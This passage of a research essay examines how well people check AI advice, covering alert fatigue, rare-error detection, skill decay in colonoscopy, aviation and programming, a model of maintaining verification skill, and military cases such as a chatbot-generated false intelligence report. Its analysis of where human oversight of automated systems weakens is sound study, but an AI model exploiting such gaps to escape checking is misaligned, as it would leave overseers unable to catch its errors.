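Once that habit is strong, people may stop distinguishing between alerts. The Boston doctors overrode 74.6% of alerts when the drug exactly matched the recorded allergy and 89.1% when it only belonged to the same group. In Alabama in 2023, the corresponding rates were 98.7% and 99%. Doctors there told Masud and colleagues that they often expected an alert and picked a meaningless reason to dismiss it. The two hospital systems used different software, so the comparison is only suggestive.

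Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) say in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* that similar override rates across all kinds of alert are better evidence of fatigue than a high rate alone. They recommend measuring fatigue as a large and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. Few researchers collect the necessary data. Of the 22 systematic reviews that Ray and colleagues examined, one defined alert fatigue in a measurable way, and three reported how often overrides were inappropriate.

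### What fewer alerts achieved

Hospitals have tried to restore attention by removing irrelevant alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before such a change and 86% afterward. The share they heeded doubled, from 7% to 14%.

A rise in the share of alerts heeded doesn't prove the pharmacists paid more attention. Suppose they had been heeding 70 of every 1,000 alerts, or 7%, and the hospital removed 500 that they always ignored. They would now heed 70 of 500, or 14%, without having changed their behaviour. The hospital would have saved them time, but to know whether it had improved their judgment, it would have to count how many important alerts they caught before and after.

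Other hospitals have sorted alerts into tiers by severity, or required doctors to justify overriding the most serious ones. Some have used machine learning to suppress alerts based on each doctor's past responses. The evidence that these methods are workable comes from single-site studies, according to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review. Learning from past responses is risky if those responses were mistakes. The doctors in Nanji's study overrode most kidney alerts, usually wrongly, so software that had learned from them might suppress those alerts.

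Masud and colleagues looked instead at whether the patient had already received the drug. They estimated that their hospital could use this to suppress 52–70% of its allergy alerts, but wanted more research on whether doing so would be safe. A 70% cut would still have left about 30,000 alerts a year.

### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

People may stop checking an accurate adviser because they so rarely find a mistake. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua presents a model in which a better AI could therefore lead to worse decisions. A person can either follow the AI or make the effort to work out the answer, which always gets it right. They make the effort only when the AI's advice leaves them unsure enough to justify it. They are always right with a useless AI, because they check every time, and with a perfect AI, because its advice is never wrong. With an AI between these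 extremes, they sometimes follow wrong advice without checking it.

To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so each one had a right answer. Recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

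Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three systems, and told those with AI how accurate their system was. Every recruiter judged four applications unaided and eight more with their assigned system, if any, learning after each whether they were right. The remaining 32 applications counted towards the results. The table gives estimates for recruiters who passed an attention check, adjusted for differences between the groups.

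| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | 20 |
| 75% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% system spent much longer on each application than those with the 85% system, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. They also opened slightly more sections of each application, but that difference could be due to chance.

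The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is much weaker. The gap of one percentage point in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). On a second measure, which also accounted for recruiters' confidence, those with the weaker AI did better by a margin of borderline statistical significance. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking" and does not mention this weakness.

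Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same figures. Recruiters with the 85% system would have scored 11 points higher if they had copied its answer every time, so Collins concluded that an employer should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. Collins doubted that another experiment would find the same difference in accuracy, but thought the difference in time was more likely to recur.

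Unlike the people in Dell'Acqua's model, the recruiters could put in effort and still get the wrong answer. They spent less time checking the better system but kept overruling it when it was right. Even those who knew their AI was almost never wrong scored only 85%. Experienced recruiters gained less from that system than inexperienced ones, apparently because they were more willing to go against its advice.

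The 85% system made about five mistakes in the 32 applications that counted, enough for an attentive recruiter to notice, while the near-perfect system made almost none. The experiment therefore can't show how well people catch errors that occur once in several hundred decisions.

### When errors are rare

In a visual search experiment published in *Nature* in 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

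Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In a 2013 study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, radiologists at an American hospital read 100 extra mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, mixed into nine months of ordinary screening. They missed 30% of the added cancers. When six radiologists read the same mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Experiments by Wolfe's group suggest that rarity mainly affects response bias. When targets are rare, people can still tell them from harmless objects about as well, but they more readily decide that nothing is there. That is often reasonable, since an ambiguous shape is less likely to be a weapon or a tumour when few images contain one.

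Checking an AI recommendation seldom means spotting a shape, so the miss rates may differ. But the reason for the shift applies equally. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in the last 300 recommendations has good grounds to think that an odd detail in the next one is harmless. This is one reason to plant known errors to keep reviewers alert.

### Five errors in a thousand recommendations

Suppose an AI system gives a ministry 1,000 recommendations, 5 of which are wrong. An official who checks them catches 90% of the errors and wrongly objects to only 5% of the good recommendations. The number of objections is

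0.90 × 5 + 0.05 × 995 = 4.5 + 49.75 ≈ 54.

About 50 of the 54 are mistaken, so the official is right roughly once in every twelve objections.

The official is in fact an excellent checker, with a d′ of 2.9, and looks unreliable only because the AI makes so few mistakes.

The official's colleagues will see only that they keep looking into objections and finding nothing, and they may conclude that the official does not understand the system or is trying to justify the job. Ancker et al. suggest that alerts lose their effect through probability matching, in which people respond to a signal about as often as responding has proved useful. If the ministry followed up one objection in twelve at random, it would stop only about one of the 13 errors in every 2,700 recommendations.

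Investigating the official's objections may still be worthwhile. If an investigation reliably shows who is right, following up every objection takes about 12 investigations for each error prevented. That would be well worth the effort for a decision about rescuing a bank, though perhaps not for one about office furniture. Obeying every objection without investigating would be a worse policy. By the break-even rule, it would be justified only if adopting a bad recommendation did more than 11 times as much harm as losing a good one.

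The official might try to regain colleagues' trust by objecting only when very sure. But without getting better at telling errors from correct advice, an official who wanted half of the objections to be right would catch only about 56% of the errors. The official would seem more reliable but would let more than four times as many errors through unopposed as before. In Wolfe's luggage experiment, misses rose by about the same factor when targets became rare.

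### From interruptions to advice

A medication alert interrupts someone who has already decided what to do. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, one clinician described opening a patient's record with a specific goal and not wanting to deal with an alert about something else. If the doctor dismisses the alert, their own decision stands.

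Inattention makes doctors reject hospital alerts, but it would probably make a minister who asks an AI system for a recommendation accept it. The minister wants an answer and may not have formed a view, so accepting the recommendation is easiest. The high override rates in hospitals are therefore no reason to expect that leaders will often reject AI advice.

Leaders also face interruptions that work like hospital alerts, such as when an aide objects to an AI recommendation or an AI agent keeps stopping to ask for approval of a decision that seemed settled. The hospital evidence applies more directly to these cases. Leaders will probably pay less attention to an aide or agent whose interruptions have rarely mattered, and they may miss one that does.

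Leaders also have far fewer cases to learn from. The New York clinicians saw thousands of reminders and alerts a year, often about the same few problems, so they had many chances to learn which ones were useful. A leader who makes 200 decisions a year with an AI system as accurate as the ministry's would receive one bad recommendation a year on average. In more than a third of years, the system would make no bad recommendations, but an aide as good as the official in the example would still raise about ten objections, all mistaken.

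## Whether the skill to check advice fades, and what practice keeps it

An aide could stay alert through years of good advice and still lose the ability to recognise a bad recommendation. Bainbridge expected this to happen to plant operators who no longer ran the plant by hand. Researchers can look for the same effect with AI by measuring how people perform once the system is taken away. The best-known results come from colonoscopy studies, which conflict with one another.

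### Colonoscopies with and without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the camera's video and marks possible growths. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

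Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before installation and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5). The rate still fell after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

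Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result may not reflect a change in the doctors' skill. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study. The centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations in the study rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later. The doctors were seeing different patients and may have had less time for each. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

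The results with the software switched on add to the doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. A change in the patients would explain why the rates with and without AI were both low after the software arrived.

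Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over decades, especially as the doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much in that time. They use this to rule out the passage of time as an explanation, but it counts equally against skill decay. Perhaps the doctors looked less carefully on days without AI because they had got used to its help. The researchers similarly suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

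Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) ran a prospective trial in Norway, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven of the doctors were fairly inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial.

| | Poland (Budzyń and colleagues) | Norway (Pedersen and colleagues) |
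|---|---|---|
| Design | Comparison of past records | Planned trial in three phases |
| When doctors worked without AI | On some days, while using AI on others | After giving up AI entirely |
| Average AI-assisted examinations per doctor | 39 | 134 |
| What counted as a success | At least one adenoma of any size | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Examinations without AI, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,753 and 1,521 |
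| Success rate without AI, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 29.7% and 30.0% |

The Polish average excludes the first 100 examinations at each centre after AI arrived. Even so, the Norwegian doctors probably had more practice with AI, and they showed no clear loss or gain once it was gone.

Pedersen and colleagues chose the size of the Norwegian trial to detect a change of five percentage points, so it could easily have missed a fall of two or three. Among the experienced doctors, the rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%. The uncertainty range for that change runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so a lasting fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have relied on it very little. If so, there was no reason for their own skill to fade.

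The two studies also counted different things. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. That figure is imprecise, but the growths the Polish doctors missed may have been mostly small. The Norwegian trial excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it would not have picked up such a change.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may do worse without AI only while they are still using it for other patients, and recover once they stop. A three-year Japanese study doesn't fit this explanation well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers 4,712 matched patients at a hospital that put the software in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who had started with high detection rates continued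 to improve without AI, while the others showed no clear change. But the study had no group that never used AI, so ordinary improvement over the three years could have hidden some loss.

Sánchez classifies the Polish result as a signal, meaning that it rests on a single study or a weak design and still needs testing. The Norwegian and Japanese results are further reasons for caution. None of these studies followed doctors who had used AI for every patient for years, and such doctors would be closer to the position of a leader who depends on AI advice.

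### Loss of skill or loss of effort

People may do worse without AI because they have lost the ability or because they no longer try as hard. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes randomised experiments in which 1,222 people did arithmetic or reading comprehension. After 10 to 15 minutes with AI help, people who lost access to it did worse than people who had never had it, and gave up more often. That is too little time to forget arithmetic, so the AI probably made them less willing to struggle with a problem.

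*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long experiment that tested something closer to checking advice. It asked 67 people to tell real news items from AI-generated ones. In each session, people judged some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that presented evidence, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21% on average, but their accuracy on the new items was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start of the study.

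Rani and colleagues conclude that AI may damage people's long-term ability to detect misinformation. Their other results make this doubtful. A lasting loss of skill should also have lowered people's accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot, but that accuracy did not change significantly over the month. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, adds that no comparison group worked without AI for the month, so the cause of the decline is uncertain. The experiment is better evidence that people learned little, since after a month of hearing why particular items were real or fake, they were not measurably better at judging new ones alone.

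An organisation needs to know whether its reviewers have lost the skill to check AI advice or are only putting in less effort. Those putting in less effort may recover quickly when they learn that the AI has failed, but those who have lost the skill will need retraining, however hard they try.

### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues studied how its prolonged use affected manual flying. They tested 16 airline pilots, according to Inside Science, the American Institute of Physics' news service. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires,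 such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

The same pattern seems to hold outside aviation. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 1998 research review that found unused skills fade faster when a task is mental or demands accuracy than when it is physical. This is discouraging for people who check advice, because checking is almost entirely mental work.

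Long experience may not protect people either. In 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann published a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots who flew a precise approach to a runway by hand. Gan and Gan report that how much the pilots had flown recently predicted their performance better than their total flying experience or the time since they had left flight school. Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that automation erodes fine motor skills. A precise approach may reveal small losses that a less exacting task would not, which could explain why their conclusion seems to conflict with the finding that pilots' manual control held up.

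Haslbeck and Hoermann did not control how much each pilot practised, so pilots who fly by hand more often may differ in other ways, such as the routes they fly or how much they enjoy hand flying. The results still suggest that an organisation should ask when its experts last did the work themselves, as well as how many years they have done it. Casner's team recommended extra practice, in the air or in simulators, and training in actively monitoring automation. According to Inside Science, Casner said pilots have to practise reasoning and troubleshooting to keep those skills.

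### Skills that never form

The pilots and most of the doctors in these studies had learned their work before they came to rely on automation. People who start their careers with AI may never acquire the skill, which *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* calls never-skilling. Never-skilling is harder to notice than skill decay because the person's performance doesn't drop, and only a comparison with people who learned without AI can show that it is lower than it would have been.

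Shen and Tamkin (2026) made that comparison in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 software developers two programming tasks that required Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half the developers, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

Developers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than those who had not. If AI had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time. Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research, reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without, although 4.15 points out of 27 is a gap of about 15 percentage points. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, the skill a person most needs to supervise an AI programmer. Developers without AI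 had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which may be how they learned to recognise them.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered more than whether they had one. Seven developers who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% on the quiz. Four who let it write everything averaged 39%. Four who kept asking it to find and fix their errors averaged 24% and were the slowest. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so better programmers may have asked better questions. The quiz came right after the tasks, so it does not show what anyone remembered months later.

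Other research also suggests that people learn when they keep doing the reasoning. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. Their later skill was more closely linked to how much they still reasoned for themselves than to how often they asked for help. Trattner describes an experiment in which secondary-school students practised mathematics with AI. Students with unrestricted help later did worse alone than students who had never had AI, but a version designed as a tutor largely avoided this harm.

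The longest study that Trattner cites followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students began using AI, their homework marks rose and their closed-book exam marks fell. The study didn't assign students to use AI, so its estimates depend on assumptions about how their marks would otherwise have changed. But we would expect this pattern if AI improves people's work while they learn less from doing it.

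Some evidence from medicine is more encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors. Software that marks a growth may also teach differently from an assistant that does the whole task, because the trainee sees what a growth looks like and still has to judge it.

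The results for inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian trial are harder to interpret. These doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before using AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. But some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, and once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, they found no clear improvement from start to end. The first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and a trainee might have hoped to improve in that time. AI could have held them back, or they could already have learned most of what practice alone would teach them. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after the first 300 colonoscopies. The trial had no group that trained without AI, so it can't show which explanation is right.

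### How a better checker can leave people less prepared

How much skill people keep also depends on how much practice their organisation is willing to pay for. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research built a model of that decision. In it, people review work for errors with the help of an automated checker that occasionally stops working, and the organisation decides how much skill they should maintain in case it fails.

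The model measures skill by how well people can tell errors from sound work, using the same d′ as before. If a person and a checker provide independent evidence, the squares of their d′ values add up. With K for the skill that comes from training and practice, G for the checker's contribution and 0.25 for what an untrained person can manage, the combined measure is

d′² = 0.25 + K + G.

Reviewers wrongly reject 5% of sound work. The share of errors they detect is then

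Φ(d′ − 1.645),

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations back into a share, the reverse of z.

Each additional piece of evidence usually helps less than the one before, so a better checker makes human skill less valuable. Suppose training raises a reviewer's skill from K = 2 to K = 3, and takes the same amount of time whichever checker is used. Detection improves by 12 percentage points with no checker, 7.5 points with a weak one (G = 2.25), and about 0.1 points with an excellent one (G = 16).

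Skill also fades from one period to the next unless practice or training replaces it. Practice means doing some routine work by hand, which is slower and more expensive than leaving it to the machine. The organisation knows all this and chooses the policy with the lowest expected cost, counting practice, training and the full harm from missed errors. Gan and Gan calculated what would happen if each of three checkers of different quality worked without interruption for a long time and then failed.

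| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Human skill, K | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors detected five periods later | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Errors detected ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

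In the model, the organisation with the best checker catches almost every error until the checker fails, and then misses nearly 80% of them. People with no special training would miss 87%, so its reviewers have kept very little of their skill. The organisation let the skill fade because keeping it was not worth the cost, not because anyone was careless or trusted the machine too much.

That choice can be reasonable. Over a long history that includes failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, against 15.0% with the weakest. It does worse only during failures, when it misses 41.3%, against 23.0% with the weakest. Aghion and Tirole's principal also did better by checking a good adviser less, but their model took the principal's ability to investigate as given. Here that ability declines, so the organisation cannot simply decide to check more when it needs to.

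If an organisation with the best checker had to keep enough skill to detect half of all errors during any failure, its costs would rise by only about 15%. Its total costs would still be less than half those of an organisation with the weakest checker. But organisations have less reason to pay for this skill if somebody else suffers the harm. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm detects 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%.

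These figures come from a simulation whose inputs Gan and Gan chose to illustrate the argument. The result holds only if the checker can substitute for human skill, whereas some tools make expertise more valuable because only an expert can interpret their output. It also depends on skill fading without practice, which the colonoscopy studies leave uncertain. Gan and Gan acknowledge that no existing evidence isolates the whole chain, in which better automation leads to less practice and then to worse detection. They propose introducing a checker to different teams in a random order and testing people without it over time. The study would have to be large, because in their example a single test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would be too imprecise to detect one period's loss of skill.

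The model also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has failed. A minister may get no warning that an AI system's recommendation is bad, since the system appears to work as usual. The minister's staff would then be short of the skill to check its advice and would also keep trusting it, much as the British breast-screening readers did when the AI missed a cancer. They might catch even fewer errors than the model predicts for a failure everyone can see.

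### Why retraining after a failure comes too late

If an organisation lets skills fade and retrains people only after the AI fails, errors will continue to arrive while people are learning. Gan and Gan give an example in which the organisation needs a skill level of 1 to meet its target, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. If skill starts at exactly 1, it falls to 0.90 after one period, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three. The organisation therefore meets its target for the first decision after the failure but misses it for the next three.

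To meet the target for all four decisions, the organisation needs to begin with

1 / 0.9³ = 1.372.

In the same model, an organisation that aims to detect half of all errors and begins with just enough skill to do so would detect only about 41% by the fourth decision. It therefore has to begin with about 37% more skill than it appears to need. If training took eight periods instead of four, it would have to begin with a skill level of 2.09, more than twice the requirement.

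The reserve can be smaller if some people are already in training, if qualified help can arrive sooner, or if working by hand during the failure keeps people's skills up. None of that helps with an urgent decision, such as whether to rescue a bank by Monday morning, because only officials who have already kept up the skill can check the analysis in time.

Changing how readily people object takes much less time than retraining them. In the simulation, when the best checker fails, reviewers who had been using it detect 21.5% of errors if they accept a 5% false-alarm rate and 50.6% if they accept 20%. This changes only their response bias, so someone has to deal with four times as many mistaken objections. The organisation can also postpone decisions or use another checker, as long as that one does not fail for the same reason.

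### Rules that require practice

Rules in nuclear power and aviation stop people from relying entirely on skills they learned long ago. A licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter to stay on active status. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning. All licence holders also take an operating test every year and practise handling certain abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

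The rule for American airline pilots is lighter, requiring at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in both training and ordinary flights, but set no minimum. It cited an increase in manual flying errors.

Three years later, the Inspector General of the Department of Transportation reported that the FAA lacked any procedure for making sure pilots kept up their manual flying as well as learning to operate and supervise automated systems. Gan and Gan report that the agency was also not in a good position to find out how often pilots flew by hand.

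Neither set of rules is known to preserve people's ability to detect errors. Gan and Gan cite no study that compares how well operators or pilots detect faults with and without the rules. Haslbeck and Hoermann found that recent flying is associated with better manual flying, which is the argument for the landing rule. But three landings do little for the ability to notice that the aircraft is not where it should be. They mostly exercise control of the aircraft, which Casner's pilots retained fairly well even without much practice.

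The reactor rules go further because they require a test as well as a minimum number of shifts. The shifts alone show only that an operator worked, and on a highly automated plant much of that work may be watching screens. The annual test and simulated emergencies require operators to show what they can do when something goes wrong. But passing a test on running a reactor doesn't show that an operator can detect a specified share of a computer's mistakes. Gan and Gan propose keeping the structure of these rules for people who check automated work, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular unaided tests and supervised return for those who fall behind. They would base the minimum on how many errors people need to detect rather than on hours.

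Such practice can come from exercises as well as real work. Gan and Gan cite a review in medical education in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. A ministry could have officials assess old cases without AI and then compare their answers with what happened. It is less certain that this would prepare them for unfamiliar cases, which are also the ones the AI is most likely to get wrong.

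An employer would also need to make sure that people didn't use AI during unaided practice. In an early version of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. They gave stricter warnings in the next version, but about a quarter still did. They got reliable results only after they switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

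## Whether the findings carry over to commanders and executives

Most participants in these studies could directly examine what they were judging, such as a scan or a job application. Commanders and chief executives mostly work from documents written by other people, who increasingly use AI to write them. Very few researchers have tested senior leaders directly, so any estimate of how far the medical findings apply to them must be based on how much their circumstances differ from a doctor's.

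### What makes checking possible

The table compares a radiologist reading mammograms, a commander deciding whether to attack or intercept something, and a chief executive deciding whether to buy a company.

| | Radiologist | Commander | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar decisions over a career | Many thousands | A handful or thousands, depending on the post and the war | A handful |
| Feedback | A biopsy or later screening usually settles the matter | Sometimes immediate, often disputed or secret | Takes years, and other causes blur it |
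| Time to check | Minutes, with the option of recalling the patient | Seconds for a missile, perhaps days for a ship | Weeks or months |
| People between the source and the decision | Almost none | Analysts, intelligence staff, planners | Managers, lawyers, bankers |
| Power to frame the question | Little, since every scan poses the same one | Some, through priorities and rules of engagement | A great deal |

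Chief executives probably learn least from experience. If one of them makes five acquisitions on the advice of an AI system that is wrong 5% of the time, there is a 77% chance that the advice will be good all five times and the executive will never see the system fail. But executives have far more time than doctors to check the advice, and they can pay other people to check it.

The medical experiments barely address the last two rows. Each person who handles information on its way to a leader may catch a mistake, but may also remove signs of where the information came from. A leader who frames the question can get a correct answer to the wrong question, or keep asking until an answer suits them. Both have happened in recent cases, one military and one commercial.

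### A chatbot's mistake in a standard report

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts of a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) revealed that the report was false and that the mistake came from a chatbot.

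An analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot drew on both public information and classified signals intelligence, and got the cargo wrong. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up the result in the usual format for intelligence reports, which apparently made it look like any other intelligence product.

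The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Military aircraft were already in the air, and two of CNN's four anonymous sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. Officials halted the operation only after they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and discovered the chatbot's mistake. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. One source said the episode "almost started a war", but the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, so there is no official account to compare with the sources'.

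Retellings of CNN's story differ on who found the mistake. Schuler credits officials who re-examined the intelligence, while The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst at Special Operations Command with finding that AI had generated the report. The case is evidence that commanders' judgment still worked if they asked for the recheck, but if an analyst happened to notice the mistake, the catch had more to do with the staff or with luck.

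Either way, commanders reading the report would have had little reason to treat it as AI advice, and may have thought they were trusting an analyst. The report's format may have worked like the citations that led physicians to accept wrong answers, because it suggested quality whether the content was a sound finding or the chatbot's error.

The commanders had formal authority throughout, but for a while an analyst and a chatbot had much of the real authority because everyone above them was reasoning from their claim. Thinking harder about the claim would not have helped much, since it was alarming but not absurd. Only someone who checked the original intelligence could see that the claim was wrong, so verifying it required access to that intelligence and somebody deciding to look. It probably also required time, which commanders would have when dealing with a ship at sea but not with an incoming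 missile.

The case can't show how often commanders catch such errors. The public knows about this one because somebody caught it, and nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports were accurate or how many false ones went unnoticed. The preparations are also weak evidence that commanders believed the report. A careful commander might well send up aircraft and ready a boarding party while staff checked the facts, and it is unclear from Schuler's account whether anyone had given a final order to board.

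More analysts could soon make the same mistake. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to give three million military and civilian personnel access to leading AI models, at all levels of classification. CNN found that different parts of the military and intelligence community were using different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produced. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports that some senior officers, including Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, have urged caution about AI on the battlefield. Their caution does little good if it does not reach the analysts who write the reports.

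### Faster targeting with fewer people

AI can also reduce the number of people between the source and the decision. The American military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and helps to identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how an army corps used it with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. In the war with Iran, the system reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days to reach them.

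When fewer people handle information, its source is less likely to get lost. But some of those 2,000 people might have noticed a mistake, and a commander who receives targets within minutes has less time to ask about any one of them. The experiments on doctors don't measure whether the benefit outweighs these drawbacks, because a doctor's AI system rarely replaces a hundred colleagues.

A strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab in late February 2026 killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report on the investigation. The main failures the investigation found were that the military had missed an intelligence analyst's note saying the site was a school and that its computer systems did not share information with one another. Earlier reports said that American forces were using AI to select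 targets on a large scale in this war, but none of this establishes that AI chose the school or made a mistake about it.

The investigation suggests that somebody in the organisation knew the truth, but that the knowledge did not reach whoever made the decision. That can happen with or without AI. Software that connected the separate systems might even have prevented it, and The Decoder notes that AI is supposed to close such gaps.

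The role of automation is clearer in two accidents from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot air defence missiles shot down friendly aircraft and killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them to a cascade of human and machine failures. The system's automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification failed, and established practice was to default to the automated settings. Crew members could still override the machine in the seconds they had, but the organisation had already decided how much to rely on it.

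Crews under the same pressure have also made the opposite mistake. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification in favor of their own, which was wrong. Requiring crews to trust the machine less would have made the Patriot accidents less likely but might not have saved the airliner.

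When decisions take seconds, senior commanders exercise their judgment beforehand, through training, default settings and the error rate they will accept. Kahn and colleagues give the example of Lavender, an AI system Israel used in Gaza to search for suspected combatants. Early reports said that operators had only seconds to review each of its suggestions. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect, and that the military's use of the system reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. Accepting a lower confidence level means accepting more mistaken targets, which is a judgment of purpose. Commanders could keep full control of that choice and still be unable to tell whether a particular suggestion was wrong.

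### Aircraft identification with an AI adviser

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task much like a Patriot operator's. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

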